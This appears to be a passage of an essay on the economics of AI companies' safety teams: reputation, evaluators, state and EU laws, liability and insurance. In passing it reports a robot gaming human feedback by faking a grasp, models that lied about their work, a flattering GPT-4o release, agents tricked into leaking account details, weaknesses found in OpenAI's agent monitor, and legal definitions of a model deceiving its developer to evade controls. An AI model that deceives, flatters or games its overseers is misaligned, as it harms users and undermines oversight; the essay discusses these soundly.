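But solving a safety problem that scale doesn't fix can still be worth money. A bank will not want a customer service agent that strangers can trick into revealing account details, and the table suggests that buying a more capable model won't prevent this. Anthropic's biology classifier let the company sell Fable 5 sooner, even though it had nothing to do with making the model smarter.

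InstructGPT is also a poor example of safetywashing, even though OpenAI reported its TruthfulQA score. Its researchers compared models of the same size and pretraining, so the gain came from the feedback, not from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can isolate a real improvement, but they warn that researchers often stop making them once a test becomes popular. Their study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests, and the models it covers are now old.

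Companies also have to separate safety work from capability work in their own accounts. Anthropic counts work that helps both equally as capability work, so safety's 6% share of its research computing might leave out a new technique like RLHF. If so, a critic who judged safety spending by that 6% would underestimate its returns.

### Whether anyone could have known

Defenders of safety teams reply that nobody can tell in advance which research will be profitable. The history of RLHF supports them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents the method, developed with DeepMind's safety team, as a step toward safe AI and as representative of the work of OpenAI's own safety team. The worry was that people can't write down exactly what they want, and that an AI system pursuing a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous.

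The first results, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), were far from a product. A person watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. They trained AI systems to play Atari games in the same way. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it.

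A product manager in 2017 would have had little reason to pay for RLHF. Many researchers thought that training AI on human judgments would be too expensive to be practical, and an early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to expand. Even people who liked the method seem to have missed its commercial value. The reader who argued with Christiano recalled him reasoning that if RLHF could make language models much easier to sell, more people trying to sell them would be working on it, though the reader admitted that this memory might be wrong.

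RLHF is good evidence that safety research can pay off unexpectedly, but a company can't tell from one success how often that happens. Suppose each project costs $10 million and a success brings in $1 billion. If one project in 50 succeeds, the average project brings in $20 million and the company should fund it. If one in 200 succeeds, the average project brings in only $5 million and the company loses money. Because RLHF worked, we would have heard about it at either success rate.

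Unpredictable benefits aren't a reason to favor safety research over other research. A project to make training cheaper might also have surprising benefits, and it is more likely to make money in the expected way. Safety teams need a further advantage, such as working on problems that product staff ignore because no customer has complained yet. They had this advantage in 2017, when few people were buying language models, so few customers could complain that the models didn't follow instructions.

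The company also has to keep the people who make the discovery. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jan Leike, ended up at Anthropic.

When a safety team's work goes into a product, the team can look less profitable than it is. At OpenAI, the effort to put RLHF into products began within the team that had developed the method, then became a separate team. The researchers who stayed moved on to harder problems with no foreseeable product. Accounts covering only the remaining team would have shown its costs but none of the revenue from its earlier work.

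## What a reputation for safety is worth

A safety team can make money for its company without improving any product if it leads people to think the company is careful. Customers may then choose the company over a rival, skilled people may work there for less, and investors may pay more for its shares. The company keeps most of these gains, because a rival that downloads Anthropic's auditing tool, for example, doesn't get Anthropic's reputation with it.

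Amodei has centered Anthropic's brand on safety and transparency, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Some critics call this safety theater. He answers that people can already verify some of the company's claims, and that the rest depends on the future.

### Customers

Customers can't inspect a model's inner workings, so they judge it partly by the seller's reputation. They also have a selfish reason to care about safety, because they benefit when the AI agent they buy doesn't deceive its users. Buying fair-trade coffee, by contrast, mostly helps a distant farmer, and ethical labels change buying habits only a little.

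People seem willing to pay for privacy. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), they could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value. People who used the service bid more than that value, although they had already accepted some risk of a leak and so should have bid less than those who avoided it. However, the label removed all doubt about leaks, and no company can guarantee that its model will never mislead anyone.

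Trust seems to bring in customers more than it raises prices. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents to handle various tasks. Each additional unit of trust in AI went with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay anything per month. If half of one group would pay, for example, about 60% of a similar group with one more unit of trust would. But among those who would pay, trust did not predict how much they would pay. The survey measured trust in AI generally, not in one company, and people who already like AI may both trust it and want to buy it.

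Surveys in which buyers say they value safety are weak evidence, because saying so requires no sacrifice. A better test would make people give something up for safety. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) did this for privacy. Each participant was shown six pairs of imaginary AI plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. A company could run a similar study in which the plans also differ in whether outsiders had tested the model for deception, and see how much more people would pay for a tested model. Many consumers also know little about the companies. Nearly everyone in the 2026 study had heard of ChatGPT, but more than a fifth had not heard of Claude.

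Customers' behavior so far is less encouraging. In 2025 several companies released capable models that sometimes lied blatantly about their work. Users complained, but many switched to those models anyway. Companies did respond to some complaints, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but users could see those faults. A model with a hidden tendency to act against its users might behave well in everyday use, so its maker would lose no customers over it until something went badly wrong.

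### Recruits

A company can offer researchers money or things they value more than money, such as freedom to publish or the feeling that their employer is responsible. It is hard to measure how much pay researchers give up for these things because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which makes it look as if the freedom costs them nothing.

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each one received. In the working version of the paper, companies that let scientists publish offered 25% less on average. A biologist offered $80,000 by a company that didn't allow publication would typically be offered about $60,000 by one that did.

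If 300 safety researchers who could each earn $1 million a year elsewhere accepted the same discount, their company would save $75 million a year. That would offset part of what it gives away by publishing their findings. But Stern's biologists are only loosely comparable to AI researchers, who earn far more and may also be able to publish at a rival company.

Scientists also differ a lot in how much extra pay they would want for giving up publishing. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would have given it up for no extra pay. Those who wanted to advance knowledge asked for more than those who mainly saw papers as a way to get a better job, and abler and better-trained scientists also asked for more. A company that stops its safety team from publishing may therefore have to pay its best people the most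 to keep them.

A safety team could also help the company hire other employees. Suppose 2,000 engineers outside the team would each earn $1 million a year, but accept 2% less because they think the company is careful. The company would save $40 million a year. The 2% is invented, but even a preference too weak for most engineers to notice could save enough to fund a good part of a safety team.

Staff retention is a poor way to test this. AI researchers change jobs often, and OpenAI has had high turnover among staff who did not work on safety. At Anthropic, money may explain why people stay. Its share sale in November 2026 was set to make thousands of employees millionaires on paper, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), and some of their promised shares had not yet vested. Repeating Stern's method with researchers who had offers from several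 AI companies would be more informative.

A reputation for safety can also attract people who later leave in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause in AI development. On the day the company's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

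### Investors

Investors should pay more for shares in a company they expect to have fewer accidents and lawsuits, so the company raises more money when it sells new shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, so a price 1% higher would have brought in another $813 million. That would pay 300 researchers $1 million a year each for more than two and a half years.

The usual way to look for such effects is an event study, which compares a company's share price after an event with the price expected from the movement of the rest of the market. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applies this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, and the falls were larger in more recent years. Investors reacted most strongly to inaccurate answers, followed in order by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

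The size of the losses is much less certain. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average loss of 21%, but from only five firms. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) used 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct and found losses of up to $89.78 million, with stronger reactions when influential media reported the news. A loss of $89.78 million would be about 0.006% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. In research on cyberattacks, share prices fall by about 0.9% on average around an attack, but the fall is no longer statistically significant once researchers account for how volatile prices are at such times and how often they move together.

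None of these studies could include Anthropic, which in November 2026 became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. They also measure what failures cost companies, and a safety team is worth that money to its company only if it prevents failures or investors believe it will.

Anthropic's own share price appears to offer much stronger evidence. On November 30, when Amodei announced the delay in training the next model, the shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added close to $200 billion to the company's value. If the announcement caused even a hundredth of the rise, shareholders gained about $2 billion from it, compared with roughly $630 million in lost profit from a six-week release delay in the earlier example.

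But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. Their buying on November 30 could have hidden a small fall caused by the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that Anthropic's October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so careful investors knew about it before they bought. The price was also volatile. It rose 17% on the first day of trading and was down about 9% the next day in a wider fall in technology shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*.

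### Why a cheap team proves nothing

Suppose a careful company and a careless one compete, and a reputation for safety is worth $100 million a year to either. A small safety team that publishes a few papers costs $10 million. If having a team convinces people that a company is safe, either company gains a net $90 million by hiring one, so both do. Outsiders then can't tell which company is careful by checking for a safety team, and once they realize this, having a team no longer earns a company the $100 million.

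Suppose a careful company and a careless one can each invite inspectors, who approve a company only after it has fixed whatever they find. Approval is worth $100 million to either company, and hosting the inspectors costs $30 million. They would find nothing serious at the careful company, so it would gain $70 million by inviting them. The careless company would have to spend another $150 million on repairs and would lose $80 million overall, so it doesn't invite them. Inviting inspectors is a costly signal, an action that persuades outsiders because a less careful company would not find it worth copying.

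A signal of safety works only if it costs the careless company more than the careful one. In this example, a $90 million safety team is no better evidence of safety than a $10 million one, because both companies could still profit from hiring it. But if the value of a good reputation rises to $200 million, perhaps because the companies are about to sell shares, the careless company will pay for the repairs and become safer.

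A cheap safety team may still be worth keeping. If every competitor has one, closing it could look alarming, so the company would be paying $10 million to avoid suspicion. But there is little evidence that customers would react, since few seemed to notice when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team.

Some of Anthropic's decisions are better candidates for costly signals. According to thezvi, Amodei's list includes support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and a 5% contribution of stock to a public benefit fund. The contribution shows generosity, but a careless company with equally valuable shares could make it too. Supporting a safety law is more informative if the law would force careless companies to change more than careful ones. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Nathan Calvin, the critic he was answering, had his own list, which included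 $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

The training delay has a different weakness as a signal. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. The October filing makes the delay somewhat more credible, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic still decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to start training.

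### A fair trade or a shield

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether companies employ alignment researchers for their research or for the publicity. Defenders of the arrangement describe it as a trade that benefits both sides. Staff who build new models can spare perhaps 5% of the company's chips, because much of their work has to happen in sequence. The alignment researchers get far more computing power than they could get elsewhere, and the company gets good publicity and perhaps slightly better models.

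Critics say a safety team that never delays a release is an easy way for a company to protect itself. They point out that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, whose claim on the company's chips could have slowed releases. Public warnings may offer the same protection with even less effort. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told reporters that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

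The defenders answer that a trade can help both sides without delaying anything. They also think a company seeking only publicity would be unlikely to choose alignment research, since using AI to cure cancer would be much more popular. They argue that if OpenAI fully worked out how to interpret its models, the benefit to everyone else would outweigh the harm of a little undeserved goodwill. They accept that all this depends on the research being good.

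As with Remmelt's criticism, a team that works as a shield would serve the company well but the public poorly. The public is most likely to lose when the company judges the team by the publicity it brings. The company may then give more chips to projects that make splashy announcements, relabel popular work as safety work, and reject safeguards that the public would dislike. Team members may also keep their opinions to themselves, even among colleagues, in case someone leaks them.

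### Letting outsiders check

Most people could not judge a technical argument that a model is safe, but many could rely on an evaluator they trust. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what it had to remove.

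Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Suppose the careless company in the example had the same power over its inspectors and used it to hide two-thirds of its problems from readers. If it had to fix only the rest, its repairs would cost $50 million instead of $150 million. Its total cost would be $80 million, less than the $100 million it would earn from a good reputation. It would then invite the inspectors too, so inviting them would no longer show that a company was careful.

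In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

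In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access." Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee would need courage to report bad news. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

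Government pressure also weakens the signal. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under a White House agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders learn less about a company when it takes a step that its rivals have also promised to take.

Even so, outside evaluators such as METR have published findings that the companies might have preferred to keep quiet. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to keep METR out. In a three-week test, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (METR, 2026). In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to build them. The report added to fears that AI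 would soon improve itself without human control.

The remaining weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. An evaluator could lose its access if it publishes too much bad news, so it might soften its conclusions. Outsiders should therefore watch whether a company keeps an evaluator after a damaging report.

A company that gives outside evaluators access still needs a safety team. METR reviews risk reports that Anthropic's own staff write, and evaluators would find little to approve at a company with no such staff. The reputation depends on both the team and the evaluators, so any estimate of its cost should include hosting the evaluators as well as paying the team.

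### When the reputation turns against the company

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, said in a public statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company." It said Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. At least 80 prominent people signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up.

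According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the center accused Anthropic of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its promises. The center's main example was Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause development unilaterally. It also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) called the center's statement an attack on the company's most valuable asset, but noted that it was an accusation about Anthropic's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

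Investors hardly seemed to mind. Anthropic first planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78, then sold them at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading. Some buyers may have cared more about owning a leading AI company than about its promises. Any damage to hiring would take longer to appear and could be more serious, since researchers who joined because of those promises have more reason than investors to care whether Anthropic breaks them.

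Anthropic's earlier promises had already exposed it to criticism by giving critics something specific to check. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024.

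Anthropic's caution also attracts the opposite criticism. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that the company's warnings about freely downloadable models are a self-serving attempt to hold back competitors. So the same reputation can lose Anthropic goodwill both among people who think it is too reckless and among those who think it is too restrictive.

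Scoring higher than its rivals on safety did little to protect Anthropic from criticism. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranked nine AI companies on safety and put Anthropic first, with a C+, and the French company Mistral last, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Four months later the institute's president, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic and urged investors to think twice. This was consistent with the ranking, because Anthropic's grade was still poor despite being the highest.

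Large, well-known companies may face more scrutiny over safety than new ones. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which an established company suffers reputational damage unless its AI is safe enough, while a newcomer can avoid that damage more easily. In the model, the established company has to give up some performance for safety, so a newcomer can compete with far less training data than the established company has.

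Share-price evidence points partly the other way, since Song and colleagues found that small firms lost more than large ones after AI failures. But their small firms were already publicly listed, and a little-known startup has less of a reputation to lose. A larger percentage loss can also be a smaller loss in dollars. A 1% fall costs a $1 trillion company $10 billion, while a 10% fall costs a $1 billion company $100 million. A safety team that prevents such a fall is worth 100 times as much to the larger company, which can also spread the team's cost over far more sales.

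## What regulators, courts and insurers make a safety team worth

The largest AI companies now have to do some safety work whether or not it is profitable. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that are very hard to obey without people who know how to test models.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has to:

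- publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- give the staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to report dangers.

One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls. The company needs someone who can notice this.

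New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same duties and thresholds (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and so does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). Illinois goes further by making companies hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Among other things, the auditor must assess whether the company has given senior people the responsibility and power to carry out its plan, so a company with nobody in charge of safety would probably get a bad report.

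| Law | Which companies have the most duties | Dates | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | In force from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
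| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Registration from January 1, 2027; plan and audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Fines, lost markets and lawsuits

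The American fines are tiny compared with the budget of a large safety team. At $1 million each, 300 researchers cost $300 million a year, so a $3 million fine would pay them for less than four days. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than half of one researcher's pay.

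The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion. If 30 compliance staff cost $30 million a year, they would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of that fine by two percentage points. A team of 300 would have to lower it by 20 points, which is only possible if the chance of paying the maximum was at least 20% without them.

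The EU can also require a company to correct a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *EU AI Act GPAI Enforcement August 2026 Readiness*. If the same company makes a fifth of its sales in Europe and earns a 40% profit on them, a complete withdrawal costs it about $77 million a week. The losses would match the maximum fine after about 20 weeks, so a shorter withdrawal would cost less than that fine unless some customers left permanently.

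In the United States, lawsuits are a bigger threat than fines. Meta's settlement with the states could cost it $12.7 billion even if no other platform joins. That is more than 4,000 times the largest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois. Only each state's attorney general can sue for violations of the California and Illinois safety rules, but both laws leave people free to sue under other laws.

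A company's internal research can become evidence against it in court, but under the new laws a large developer in California can no longer legally avoid looking for catastrophic risks. If it looks carelessly, lawyers could compare its published assessment with what happened.

These laws may discourage ambitious promises, because all three states can fine a company for breaking its own safety plan. If a company promises to stop training whenever a test finds a certain danger, it can break the law by continuing. It probably can't if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures". After OpenAI's trouble with its promise of computing power, its lawyers would have a good argument for the vaguer kind of plan.

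### Compliance staff and researchers

The laws require companies to assess, reduce and report on risks, but not to discover how to supervise models smarter than people, publish new training methods or give away auditing tools. If a company with a 300-person safety team can meet all its legal duties with 30 people, the laws are a good reason to employ those 30 but not the other 270.

The boundary moves as models get better. A company can't report that a model is deceiving it if the model can fool every available test. Somebody then has to invent a better test, but it doesn't have to be this company, which could use a free one such as Petri.

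Legal requirements also reduce what the company would save by closing its safety team. If 30 of the team's 300 people do work that the law requires, the company has to keep them or hire replacements, so it would save $270 million a year instead of $300 million.

### Liability, and where it stops

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if the victims are strangers. Liability therefore partly makes up for the company's inability to charge strangers for protecting them. It matters least when the victims are customers, because customers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that liability generally has a bigger role in economic models when accidents hurt outsiders, who have no such influence on the company.

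A company can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In a simple version where the company always pays for the accidents it causes, it chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × min(H, A),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, H is the harm and A is what the company has to lose. Society would want it to minimize x + p(x) × H. The two are the same as long as A is at least as large as H. Above that point, extra harm costs the company nothing.

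Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a $300 million safety team could reduce that chance to 0.4%. The team would lower the expected harm by $600 million, so society would gain $300 million. But a company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the team would lower its expected loss by only $120 million, and the company would lose a net $180 million by employing it. A company worth $50 billion would break even, and one worth $100 billion or more would gain as much as society does.

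Liability gives the largest companies the strongest reason to be careful, because they have the most to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* used finances from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, to assess which companies could pay $20 billion in damages. Google and Microsoft clearly could, while several startups might have gone bankrupt. Anthropic's shares have since been worth more than $1 trillion. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out, so Anthropic couldn't necessarily pay victims that much. But its owners would lose the value whether it went to victims or disappeared, so they have more reason to prevent a disaster than they had in 2025.

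The same work concluded that the race between companies probably distorts their decisions more than the limit on what they can pay. The author's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition about two people, but it fits the earlier estimates of how much a company can lose by falling behind.

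Liability gives companies no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue or be sued. Governments may also weaken this incentive for smaller disasters. If a company seems essential to the economy or national security, its owners may expect the government to rescue it or pay for the cleanup, and will then treat less of the harm as their own loss.

### Character.AI and Grok

Two cases suggest that legal pressure can make AI companies add safeguards quickly. In both of them, it came after people had been hurt.

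Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old user in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself, and his mother sued the company that October. Character.AI announced new protections for minors at about the same time. In December, days after families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed. That October, with more lawsuits under way and senators proposing to ban AI companions for minors, the company said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

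The order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. Safeguards take more than a day to design, so Character.AI must have started work on the first ones before the Florida lawsuit became public. It may have been responding to the boy's death, to bad publicity or to the lawsuit it expected. Legal pressure is a more likely explanation for the ban on open-ended chats, because teenagers liked those chats and the company gave up part of its business by ending them.

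Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI. Around the end of 2025, people on the social network X began using it to turn photos of women and children into sexualized images. On January 9, 2026, after complaints from several governments, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general announced another investigation on January 14, and the same day X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

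The stronger restriction came after two countries had cut off access and a regulator had opened a case, but before anyone had fined the company over the images. The threat of losing more markets may have been enough to prompt it.

A safety team that had tested Grok's image tools before their release could have predicted this misuse, and fixing the tools then would have cost less than fixing them during several investigations. But both cases involved visible harm and victims who could complain, so they are weaker evidence about whether a company will pay to prevent a rare disaster that has not happened before.

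### What insurers could pay for

Insurance can replace a rare, enormous loss with a yearly premium. If a company has a 1% yearly chance of a claim that uses up $20 billion of coverage, a fair premium is $200 million a year. A safety team that halves that chance should save the company $100 million a year, provided the insurer can tell that the team has done so. If it can't, the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to employ the team than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for accidents.

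Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, and make it pay the first part of any claim. They can also fund research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of car insurers, who together fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

An insurer that covers several AI companies can make money from research that none of them would fund alone. If a $10 million study reduces expected claims by $4 million at each of four companies, any one company would lose $6 million by paying for it, but an insurer that covers all four would gain $6 million. Companies are usually discouraged from funding research when much of the benefit goes to others, but the insurer saves on claims when those others are also its customers.

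Insurers have reason to fund only research that reduces claims on products they already cover, not a speculative new way of building AI that might be safer in ten years. They may also charge too little in order to win customers, or encourage companies to complete checklists and hide information instead of reducing risk.

Existing insurance policies don't cover most of the worst risks. Insurers almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Even companies with several large policies rarely have more than about $20 billion of coverage in total. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

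A company that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes that governments make large AI developers buy catastrophe insurance, preferably from a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has a reason to be optimistic about insurance. But he argues against a broad requirement that would cover routine accidents, even though it would presumably bring companies like his more business.

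### Rules that burden rivals

A company that already employs a safety team may gain from a law that makes its competitors hire one. Critics often suspect this when AI companies support regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53 while several industry groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

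The advantage from these laws is probably small. If Anthropic already has the 30 people it needs, and a rival with $50 billion in revenue has to spend $30 million to hire its own, the rival loses 0.06% of its revenue. Most startups pay very little, because the main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A law that made careless companies delay a dangerous model would give careful companies a much larger advantage. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost about $630 million in profit. A selfish company with a good safety team should therefore want strict rules on testing before release much more than rules on paperwork.

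Regulation can also make a safety team worth less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for settings such as hospitals. The developer first chooses how safe to make the AI, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, as the provider and its customers share gains in Tsoy's model.

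In a simple case, each point of safety brings in $4 million, which the two firms split equally, and adding x points costs a firm x² million dollars. With no regulation, each firm adds one point, because any more would cost it more than its share of the added revenue. The product then has two points of safety, and each firm makes a profit of $3 million.

Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 1.9 points. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 1.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises to $3.8 million, while the specialist pays for all 1.9 points and keeps only $190,000. The product is less safe than it was without the rule, and a developer that had a safety team now makes more money by closing it.

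If the regulator instead requires 1.5 points from the developer and 3 points from the finished product, each firm adds 1.5 points and makes $3.75 million. Both earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is safer. Each firm was willing to do more if it could be sure the other would too, and the rule gives them that assurance.

This example keeps the split of revenue fixed, while Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over it. They find that weak rules that apply only to specialists backfire in a wide range of cases. The American laws avoid this mistake because they apply to the developers. But they mostly require a company to describe and follow its own plan, and they set no minimum level of safety, so they can't guarantee the gains in the last example.

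### The Pentagon dispute

A company can also lose the government's goodwill by being cautious. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

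Anthropic sued. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely agreed with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. These warnings don't show that it lost any sales. Any loss is hard to see in Anthropic's total revenue, which still exceeded OpenAI's in the third quarter, because a company can lose government contracts and some nervous customers that supply the government while its other sales grow much faster. Other customers may have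 liked the refusal. Measuring the effect would require comparing sales to military contractors with sales to similar businesses that don't work for the government.

Little of what the dispute cost Anthropic should be attributed to its safety team, because the disagreement was about what the military could do with the models. Anthropic could have accepted the government's terms while employing the same researchers, or refused them without employing any.

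### When one company's accident harms them all

Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models caused no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

In nuclear power, one company's accident has hurt other companies too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the whole American industry faced public anger and stricter regulation. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

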